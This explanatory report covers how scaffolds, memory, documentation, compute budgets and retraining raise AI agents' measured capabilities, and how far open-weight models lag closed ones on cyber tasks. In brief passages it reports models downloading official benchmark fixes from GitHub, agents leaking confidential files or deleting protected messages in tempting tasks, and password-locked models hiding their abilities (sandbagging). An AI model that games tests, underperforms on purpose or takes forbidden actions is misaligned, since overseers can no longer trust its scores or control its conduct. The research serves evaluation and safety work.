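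Testing for the best case is also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. A person had to step in once, when the agent could no longer find some credentials it had stored. An automatic benchmark would probably have recorded this as a failure. A larger experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000. Evaluators are unlikely to repeat such runs hundreds of times, and a single success shows that a task is possible but not how often the agent would complete it.

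### Expressing the gap as training computation

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a coding test may represent very different improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *F* is given some improvement, such as a new scaffold, the gain is the ratio *F*′/*F*, where *F*′ is the estimated training computation that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.

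Suppose that ten times as much training computation adds 10 points to a score, and that the next tenfold increase adds another 10. A scaffold that adds 15 points is then worth one and a half tenfold steps:

10^(15/10) ≈ 32.

The scaffold raises the score by 15 points, as much as training the model with 32 times the computation would. That multiple depends heavily on the test. On a test where ten times the training computation adds only 3 points, the same 15-point gain is equivalent to 10^(15/3), or 100,000, times as much computation. The multiple is larger because extra training raises that score less, not because the scaffold is better.

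Davidson and colleagues used published results, without running their own experiments, and found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would. Some matched an increase of more than twentyfold. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They had little confidence in individual figures. For one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, their formula gave an equivalent increase of 1,200,000 times, and they said some of these estimates looked implausible. The gains from different techniques also probably don't multiply when the techniques are combined.

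Makers have since built many of the techniques into how they train and run their models. On many benchmarks, asking a model to reason step by step helped as much as increasing its training computation more than ninefold. Today's reasoning models do this without being asked, so a developer who adds the instruction now would probably gain much less. The measure also doesn't work for many agents. A model without a terminal cannot run a program however long its maker trains it, so no *F*′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

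### What METR found in 2024

In 2024, METR published a comparison of versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 195 tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs and research questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each task. GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions succeeded 5% of the time in a basic scaffold with two tools. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time in the same scaffold.

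METR then tried to improve the scaffold by switching to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Success rose eight points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of about six points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been between zero and about 16 points.

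The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough idea of how large METR's improvement was. METR found that OpenAI's training between the raw model and the June release added 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues equate that replacement with around ten times the training computation. On this scale, METR's eight points equal 10^(8/26), or about twice the computation, and even 16 points would equal only about four times. Both figures are lower than most in the 2023 survey.

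So GPT-4 did have a large elicitation gap, but OpenAI had closed most of it before any customer could build on the model. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise an agent's ability dramatically once the maker has trained the model competently for such work. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had tried only some of the obvious techniques, could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and had not concentrated on dangerous tasks, where OpenAI might have done less. However, the study could have exaggerated the gains it measured, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and had picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents.

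METR found that OpenAI's training had an effect comparable to one step between models, and that METR's own scaffolding had a clearly smaller effect. Later writers sometimes overstate this result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), for example, cites METR as showing that differences due to elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions. The paper argues more convincingly that a capability claim which leaves out the elicitation method is only a claim about a test configuration.

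METR also ran two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent, so a small developer can use a well-known scaffold and still get lower scores than the model's maker reports.

METR's agents stopped improving before they reached 500,000 tokens, but the models AISI tests keep improving at budgets many times larger. In 2024 evaluators could run an agent until it stopped making progress and be fairly sure they had seen its best performance. Doing that now costs far more, and the part of the gap due to inference budgets has probably grown since METR measured it.

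### How evaluators try to bound the gap

Before releasing a model, a maker wants to know the most that outsiders could get it to do. Ordinary testing provides only a lower bound. To estimate an upper bound, evaluators use human-bounding elicitation, in which they hire a red team to act as outside users and try as hard as it can to get a dangerous result. If the team is larger, more skilled and better equipped than the people it represents, and still fails, those people will probably fail too. A hundred full-time specialists can plausibly stand in for a lone criminal. They also read the same published research, so a new technique that helps the criminal will help them as well.

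No team can stand in for the whole research community in this way. Thousands of people will work on a popular model for years, and some will invent methods that did not exist when the red team finished. The usual answer is to bound only what people can do with present methods, and to repeat the tests at intervals as scaffolds and fine-tuning improve. Each bound needs to hold only until the next round. This works when the model stays on the maker's servers, because the maker can add safeguards or withdraw access if later tests reveal something worrying. A maker that has published the weights can repeat the tests but cannot take back the copies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls for thorough elicitation before release when the maker will have no control afterwards. It also asks makers to publish their results as lower bounds, with the conditions under which they obtained them.

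A safety margin allows for improvements that outsiders make between rounds of testing. If *M* is the level that the maker measured and *T* is the danger threshold, the maker adds safeguards before *M* reaches *T*, once *M* ≥ *T* − *δ*, where *δ* is the largest improvement it expects from outsiders before the next test. Davidson and colleagues give an early example from Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as reached when the model passed half the tasks. The 10% rule makes sense because users can try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 88%.

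The right size for *δ* depends on how fast people improve a model after its release. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer some evidence from about 7,000 versions of open models dating from 2022 to 2026. They grouped models by the computation spent on their original training and estimated the score that only the top 2% of further-trained versions exceeded. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to one period still held in the next, with the share of newer models below the limit within about two percentage points of the expected share. On difficult mathematics, the limit kept rising. A fixed margin might therefore be enough for tests of knowledge but would soon be too small for mathematics. The benchmarks consist of questions rather than long agent tasks, so the results may not apply to hacking or autonomous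 research.

AISI currently tries mainly to make elicitation depend less on individual flair. Its researchers follow a checklist that covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot, keeping tuning data separate from test data and reporting failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat them. The techniques include tools, agent scaffolds, picking the best of several answers and having copies of a model criticize one another. The International Network warns that quantization or a faulty configuration can make the same model perform worse, so evaluators should first check that they can roughly reproduce the maker's published scores. Without this check, a hobbyist running a model at home may unknowingly test a degraded copy.

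All these methods assume that the model is performing as well as it can. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on the abilities of a model that deliberately underperforms. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, and found that fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover those abilities.

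### Drawing out an ability or creating one

When a model does better after extra work, the work may have drawn out an ability the model already had, or it may have created a new one. Whether the maker missed something depends on which happened. If a hobbyist's scaffold draws out an existing skill, the maker could in principle have found it before release, but the maker's tests may have been good if the hobbyist gave the model a new skill by training it on new material.

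Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limited budgets. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They include the word "practically" because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so without it even a model that generates random tokens would count as able to write any proof.

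Reinforcement learning can appear to create an ability when it only elicits one the model already had. Suppose training rewards good answers but penalizes the model, with strength *β*, for moving far from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of answer *a* against answer *b* are the original odds multiplied by *e*^((*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ)/*β*), where *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the two rewards. If the correct answer starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a wrong one, and its reward is higher by 7*β*, the multiplier is *e*⁷, about 1,100, and the correct answer becomes slightly more likely than the wrong one. On a test that allows one attempt, the model goes from almost certain failure to success about half the time, although it could already produce the answer before training.

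One way to test whether training created an ability or the original model already had it is to sample the original model many times. If its success rate is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer. An evaluator who can run that many attempts and recognize a correct answer would say the ability was already there, while one who can run only ten would probably say that training created it. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the available computation, so two researchers can disagree about the same result without either having made a mistake.

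Researchers also disagree about reinforcement learning. Many credit it with creating reasoning abilities, since it can reward solutions that no human demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can help create abilities, but only when something else expands the range of solutions the model can find, such as a search that keeps promising half-finished solutions, a tool or new information from outside. Ordinary sampling almost never completes tasks that need a long chain of unlikely steps. Zhang and colleagues' data do not settle the dispute. Before further training, models already score close to the best that later training achieves on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. That gap could reflect ability the models already had but did not show, or ability that training added.

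Some scaffolds, such as a clearer prompt, help a model use abilities it already has, while others add something new. A search tool gives the model facts that were never in its parameters, just as the weather function in Willison's example supplied a temperature that the model could only have guessed. The formal definition of the gap does not distinguish between the two and counts whatever a method achieves within the budget. That suits a developer who wants to know what an agent can do once it is running. But if the methods include fine-tuning and the budget is large enough, the definition also counts teaching the model an entirely new skill, so an evaluator who wants to measure hidden ability has to limit the training as well as the cost.

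## What a small team gains by changing the software around a model

A developer who cannot change a model's parameters can still change its scaffold and inference budget. The argument's second premise is that cheap changes of this kind bring out abilities beyond what the maker tested. Experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on this point. One startup's scaffold raised a model's score on a set of unfamiliar games from under 1% to 36%, but METR replaced its own plain scaffolds with two heavily engineered commercial ones and could not detect an improvement. Both results are believable because the models had very different starting points.

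### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, isn't told the rules or the goal, and learns what each action does by trying it. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and an agent finishes it in *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. An agent can therefore finish some levels and still get a total near zero if it takes many more actions than a person would.

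*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier model ARC Prize tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. These models saw only the last few boards and had no tools. In *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the startup Symbolica announced a score of 36.08% with the same Opus 4.6 on the 25 public games. Its agents passed 113 of 182 levels and cost $1,005 to run, while the model alone had scored 0.25% and cost $8,900. In Symbolica's scaffold, one agent assigns work to four others (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), and they all update a shared database of hypotheses.

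In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News thread, lairv relayed Symbolica's claim that the scaffold was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objected at once that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at its prompts. A programmer who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's toolkit, though not on this project, answered that the toolkit is general but that any scaffold has to describe the tools for the job at hand. The programmer thought it was worth finding out how an agent would do with an efficient way to play the games and no hints about their solutions. Other readers complained about the choice of games. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize holds back another 110 games and does not accept public scores as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems on the public games.

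In a later paper, *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team of four at Duke University, gave an ordinary coding agent a text file that recorded every action and the resulting board, which the agent could search with code. They used a prompt of about 30 lines and no helper agents. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with their scaffold, against 39.0% for Symbolica's runs under the same updated scoring rules, so elaborate advice about these games was unnecessary for a gain of this size. The log also raised GPT-5.6's average best result over five successive games of NetHack, a long dungeon game, from 13.5% to 24.5%.

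In the Duke results, at least half of Opus 4.6's rise from the plain setup came from running it in Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code. The log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points, depending on the model, so Opus 4.6 must have scored between 21% and 27% in Claude Code without it.

The log was useful only in combination with code. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% with a full set of tools and no log, and 23.1% with a log that it could only read. With the log, adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and adding tools for writing files raised it to 41.2%. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. The agent with the log wrote a small program that imitated the game, used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%.

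ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect from memory alone. The foundation ran the model on 55 unpublished games in two official setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, with OpenAI's memory features | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, with memory features |
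|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, its score at low effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0%, and the cost fell by almost half. The effort setting, which made a large difference on the standard setup, then hardly mattered. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should succeed on the standard setup. The scores with memory are a better guide to what Astra can do in a finished product.

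By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the memory features and 70.3% without them, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

General-purpose software now does about as well on the public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every level using a basic loop, a terminal, file tools and a log borrowed from the Duke design. Strands compares its score on the public games with the 30.16% listed for Opus 5, which is the official score, so the difference overstates what the scaffold contributed.

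### Instructions for unfamiliar software

A developer can accidentally withhold information from a model, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 do on purpose. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. When the models ran in OpenClaw with no further guidance, they completed between 0% and 8% of the ordinary tasks. With added documentation for each service and a page of ten rules, such as processing every item in a list, not just the first few, they completed between 39% and 63%.

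Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor". Between 39% and 65% of the unaided runs ended within three steps, and the agents invented commands. The models could do office work but did not know how to operate these services. The gain might be smaller on new tasks, because the team refined its instructions on the same tasks it used for the final scores.

The documentation made the agents more dangerous as well as more useful. On 24 other tasks, which tempted the agents to leak confidential files or delete protected messages, the rate of harmful actions rose from 0–4% to 7–23%. A developer who tested such an agent before writing the documentation would have found it useless and safe, and neither finding would have held once the documentation was added. In the notation used earlier, this is a case of *D* < *C* ≤ *M*, where the developer's poor setup hides an ability that the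 maker knows about. Small developers probably make this mistake far more often than they discover something new.

### One good scaffold against another

Once an agent has a terminal, a record of its own actions and adequate instructions, more engineering adds much less. In February 2026, METR compared its general scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, using its usual measure, the length of the software tasks each agent could manage. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions at each step and copies of the model rate them.

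To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you would expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that it did slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens and raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed.

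The test may understate what the two products can do, since their designers expect a person to check in. Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. A hobbyist who uses an agent interactively might notice an advantage that METR could not measure in its automatic runs. METR also thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could make both products moderately better.

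*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found similarly small differences. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, through three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in one scaffold and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in one and 46% in each of the others, but with only 50 tasks, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 18 points. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same guides to debugging and testing. This made the comparison fair, but it removed the differences in information that mattered most in ClawsBench.

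The most striking figure Vats and Golev report is that one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. The figure is somewhat doubtful. With Qwen, Goose's reported total comes to about 750 tokens per turn, and it is hard to believe that software that resends a growing conversation at every step would use so few. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, which may explain a good part of the ratio.

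Neither study showed how much scores would have varied if the researchers had run the same agent again. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent, the tiny scaffold described earlier, and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Switching models changed 26%.

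On the other 445 problems, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a margin of about one point either way. This is much better evidence that a short program can match a large one at repairing code than the published scores of different systems are. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard problems, Mini-SWE-Agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38.

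Liu and Han had to discard their first runs because, when given web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A hobbyist who added a browser and saw the score jump could easily have believed that the agent had become a better programmer.

### When a model and a scaffold fit badly

Liu and Han found a few real differences between scaffolds, but which scaffold did better depended on the model. With Qwen3.8 27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the 445 problems was 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds'. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 34 of its attempts ended that way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than Mini-SWE-Agent. A developer can gain a good deal by finding and fixing a mismatch between scaffold and model, but switching models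 can undo that gain.

A faulty connection between an agent and a test can lower the score more than flaws in the agent or the test itself. Liu and Han cite another team's study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A developer who published only the improvement would seem to have made a breakthrough, even though only the adapter had changed.

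Starace (2026), an independent researcher, found large differences among working scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He registered his predictions before collecting the data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research and reading files. In the ReAct scaffold, the model decides on each action as it goes. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a full plan before acting. He planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished.

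The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, leaving out attempts that a software defect spoiled.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Some of that gap may be due to better tools rather than planning. Starace ran ReAct with the tools of an existing test suite, which had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. With Opus, both of those scaffolds improved on ReAct by nearly the same amount, which better tools would explain, though planning could too.

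The software defect makes the size of the gap uncertain. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, which ended many attempts in the two planning scaffolds. Opus's gap is 14 points if those attempts count as failures and 28 if they are left out, but the second figure could be too high if the error occurred mostly on difficult questions. Starace had also switched off reasoning in all five models to save money. A written plan may have replaced thinking the models would otherwise have done unprompted, so developers who leave reasoning on might gain less.

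Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT looked for the same effects in results that others had collected for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of models on several agent benchmarks. In the best cases, a scaffold built for a benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. The group estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would be worth two years of progress. On GAIA, however, switching to a specialized scaffold improved some models and made others worse.

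Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, but that finding depends on which scaffolds the data included. Their baseline was a general-purpose scaffold in which the model acts only by writing Python, and they warn that a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look far better. Liu and Han report the opposite pattern on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds and by 16.8 points across twelve models.

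A standard scaffold can easily hide a model's ability. *CORE-Bench* tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's findings from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the leaderboard's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. After checking the remaining failures by hand, the leaderboard's team accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and dropped one impossible task, which raised the score to 95%. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost ten points higher with the leaderboard's scaffold than with Claude Code. The team suspects either that Anthropic had tuned its newer models for Claude Code or that detailed instructions written for weaker models had begun to hinder stronger ones.

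### Buying more computation

Scaffolds often raise scores partly by spending more money. *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), by the startup Symbolica, describes a 350-line scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on an earlier set of puzzles from 28.15% to 49.58%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $1.37 to $10.40. The comparison doesn't show how much the plain model would have improved with the same money.

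In the Duke experiments, Fox and colleagues raised Claude Fable 5's limit from 500 to 2,000 actions per game, and the better result of two attempts rose from 82.1% to at least 97.4%. A single pass through the 25 games with the longer limit cost about $1,500, including $298 for one difficult game. A startup can afford that, as can a determined hobbyist who runs it only once.

The simplest way to use more compute is to run the system again. GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2% on a single run, but taking the best of five runs on each game gave 60.1%. Developers can use the games' scores to pick the best run, but they often have no comparable measure in real work.

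Extra spending can also fail to improve results. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. METR's fourfold increase for Opus 4.5 had no visible effect either. More steps had probably stopped helping these agents, whereas the agents in AISI's simulated networks kept improving as their budgets grew.

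### What the makers already knew

A small team fully satisfies the second premise only if it gets more from a model than the model's maker did. Most of the large gains don't meet this requirement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI knew before release what better memory would do. Anthropic builds Claude Code and can train its models to work well in it, so it was well placed to know that Opus 4.5 performed better there. ClawsBench shows that an agent needs to know the commands for Gmail, which would not surprise anyone at a frontier laboratory.

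Opus 4.6's result on ARC-AGI-3 is a better candidate. Symbolica was publishing results with that model six weeks before the benchmark's launch, so Anthropic's release tests almost certainly did not include these games. Anyone who relied on the official score of 0.50% would have badly underestimated the model. Its ability to play these games was undocumented, but it was not a new kind of ability, because Anthropic marketed Opus 4.6 for programming and the successful agents played largely by writing programs.

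NetHack may be another example. The Duke group's best first game with GPT-5.6 scored 25.7%, while the best published game by the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 20.6%. Duke's figure is the best of ten games and Astra's is the best of five, so Duke had more chances to get a lucky high score. Astra also played in a standard scaffold that showed it only the last 16 observations. An older model with a good log may well beat a newer one with a poor memory, but we can't tell from these scores what OpenAI had measured in private.

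The evidence described here shows that small teams can greatly exceed *published* scores when the published setup lacks memory, tools or information. No experiment compares a small team's score with the maker's best internal score on the same task. Makers also hear about such results quickly and sometimes help fund them. Symbolica, for example, thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for donated credits in its work on the earlier puzzles.

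All of these teams knew what they had gained because they measured it. The Duke group's code is public, so a hobbyist can copy the log into an agent for another purpose without running a benchmark. That hobbyist may get a real improvement and never learn its size.

### Do better models need less help?

If scaffold gains shrink as models improve, the second premise will weaken with every release. Symbolica's results on the earlier puzzles seem to show the gains shrinking. The last column of the table below gives the share of the plain model's failures that the scaffold eliminated.

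| Model | Plain | With scaffold | Gain in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 21.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 10.5 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 6.3 | 30% |

The scaffold eliminated roughly the same share of failures each time, but the gain in points falls by more than two thirds because better models had fewer failures to eliminate. The middle row is approximate because the plain GPT-5.2 score covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles.

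On some tasks, a better scaffold does add less as models improve. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared published results on SWE-bench Verified and found that the scaffold OpenHands beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenHands had 29% fewer failures than Mini-SWE-Agent with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer one. In the paper's own tests on harder code repairs, OpenCode's lead over Mini-SWE-Agent shrank from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with a newer one. Hu and colleagues suggest that scaffolds add less here because makers have trained their models heavily on this popular kind of task.

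The pattern reversed when the team asked agents to rebuild whole programs from scratch. Only the newest models could consistently use the more complex scaffold. The team then added parts to Mini-SWE-Agent one at a time. Helper agents designed for this task raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, while general-purpose helpers lowered it, and compressing the conversation to save tokens lowered it by 4.9 points. All the parts together raised the score from 42.9% to 50.3%, close to the same model's 52.3% in Claude Code. A small team can thus build most of what a commercial scaffold offers if it tests each part.

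Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap of all. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, although they say their data cannot show a trend over time.

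The answer can even depend on how researchers summarize a single experiment. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds on very small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. As the models grew, the leading scaffold's score rose from 0.664 to 0.968 and that of another scaffold, pi, rose from 0.172 to 0.893, so the gap between them shrank from 0.492 to 0.075. But the gap between the best and worst scaffolds showed no clear change, because a third scaffold stayed far behind.

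Makers can try to train the benefits of a scaffold into the model itself, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* by training models on records of a scaffold at work. The trained models still did significantly worse than the original model did inside the scaffold, including on competition mathematics. The experiments used small models, but there is a general reason to expect some limit, because a scaffold can call a model many times and store results between calls, and training does not give a single call those advantages.

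Strong models write more of their own software. Strands counted 734 scripts that Opus 5 produced over the 25 games. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in the Duke scaffold, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, extended it with rules for combat, and then added a program to predict the movements of patrols. A developer no longer has to supply such parts, which may explain why elaborate scaffolds often tie with simple ones. The developer still has to provide a terminal to run the programs and a record of what has happened, because the model can't supply these itself, however well it programs.

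## What a small team gains with models it can download and retrain

A developer who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it as well as build any scaffold around it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so the developer starts with a weaker model. A small team could still bring out abilities that the maker never tested, if the maker did little testing or if cheap retraining improves the model a lot.

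### The lag behind closed models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. It measures the lag by finding a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and reverse engineering. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as comparable to that of Opus 4.6.

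The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this result less, because it used few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Claude run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs until DeepSeek raised its prices in August. The extra runs would have helped less than that ratio suggests, since V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, and it judges, without having measured the difference, that its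 results probably underestimate them slightly.

Later open models have done better. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on the same network, on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

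In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined index of cyber tests. Their estimate of 6-7 months is at the top of AISI's range, but the two estimates come from different tests, so they do not establish that the gap has grown. It may have grown, because in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would match them.

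The lag in general ability is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a public closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both figures may understate the lag. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions, which model makers cannot train for.

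Most hobbyists cannot run the largest open models at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. A copy of that analysis at Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500, and warns that the real lag may be longer because makers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. If the same lag holds for hacking, a home machine could match Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But the finding is based on question-answering tests and user ratings of chatbots, and small models tend to struggle more on long agent tasks.

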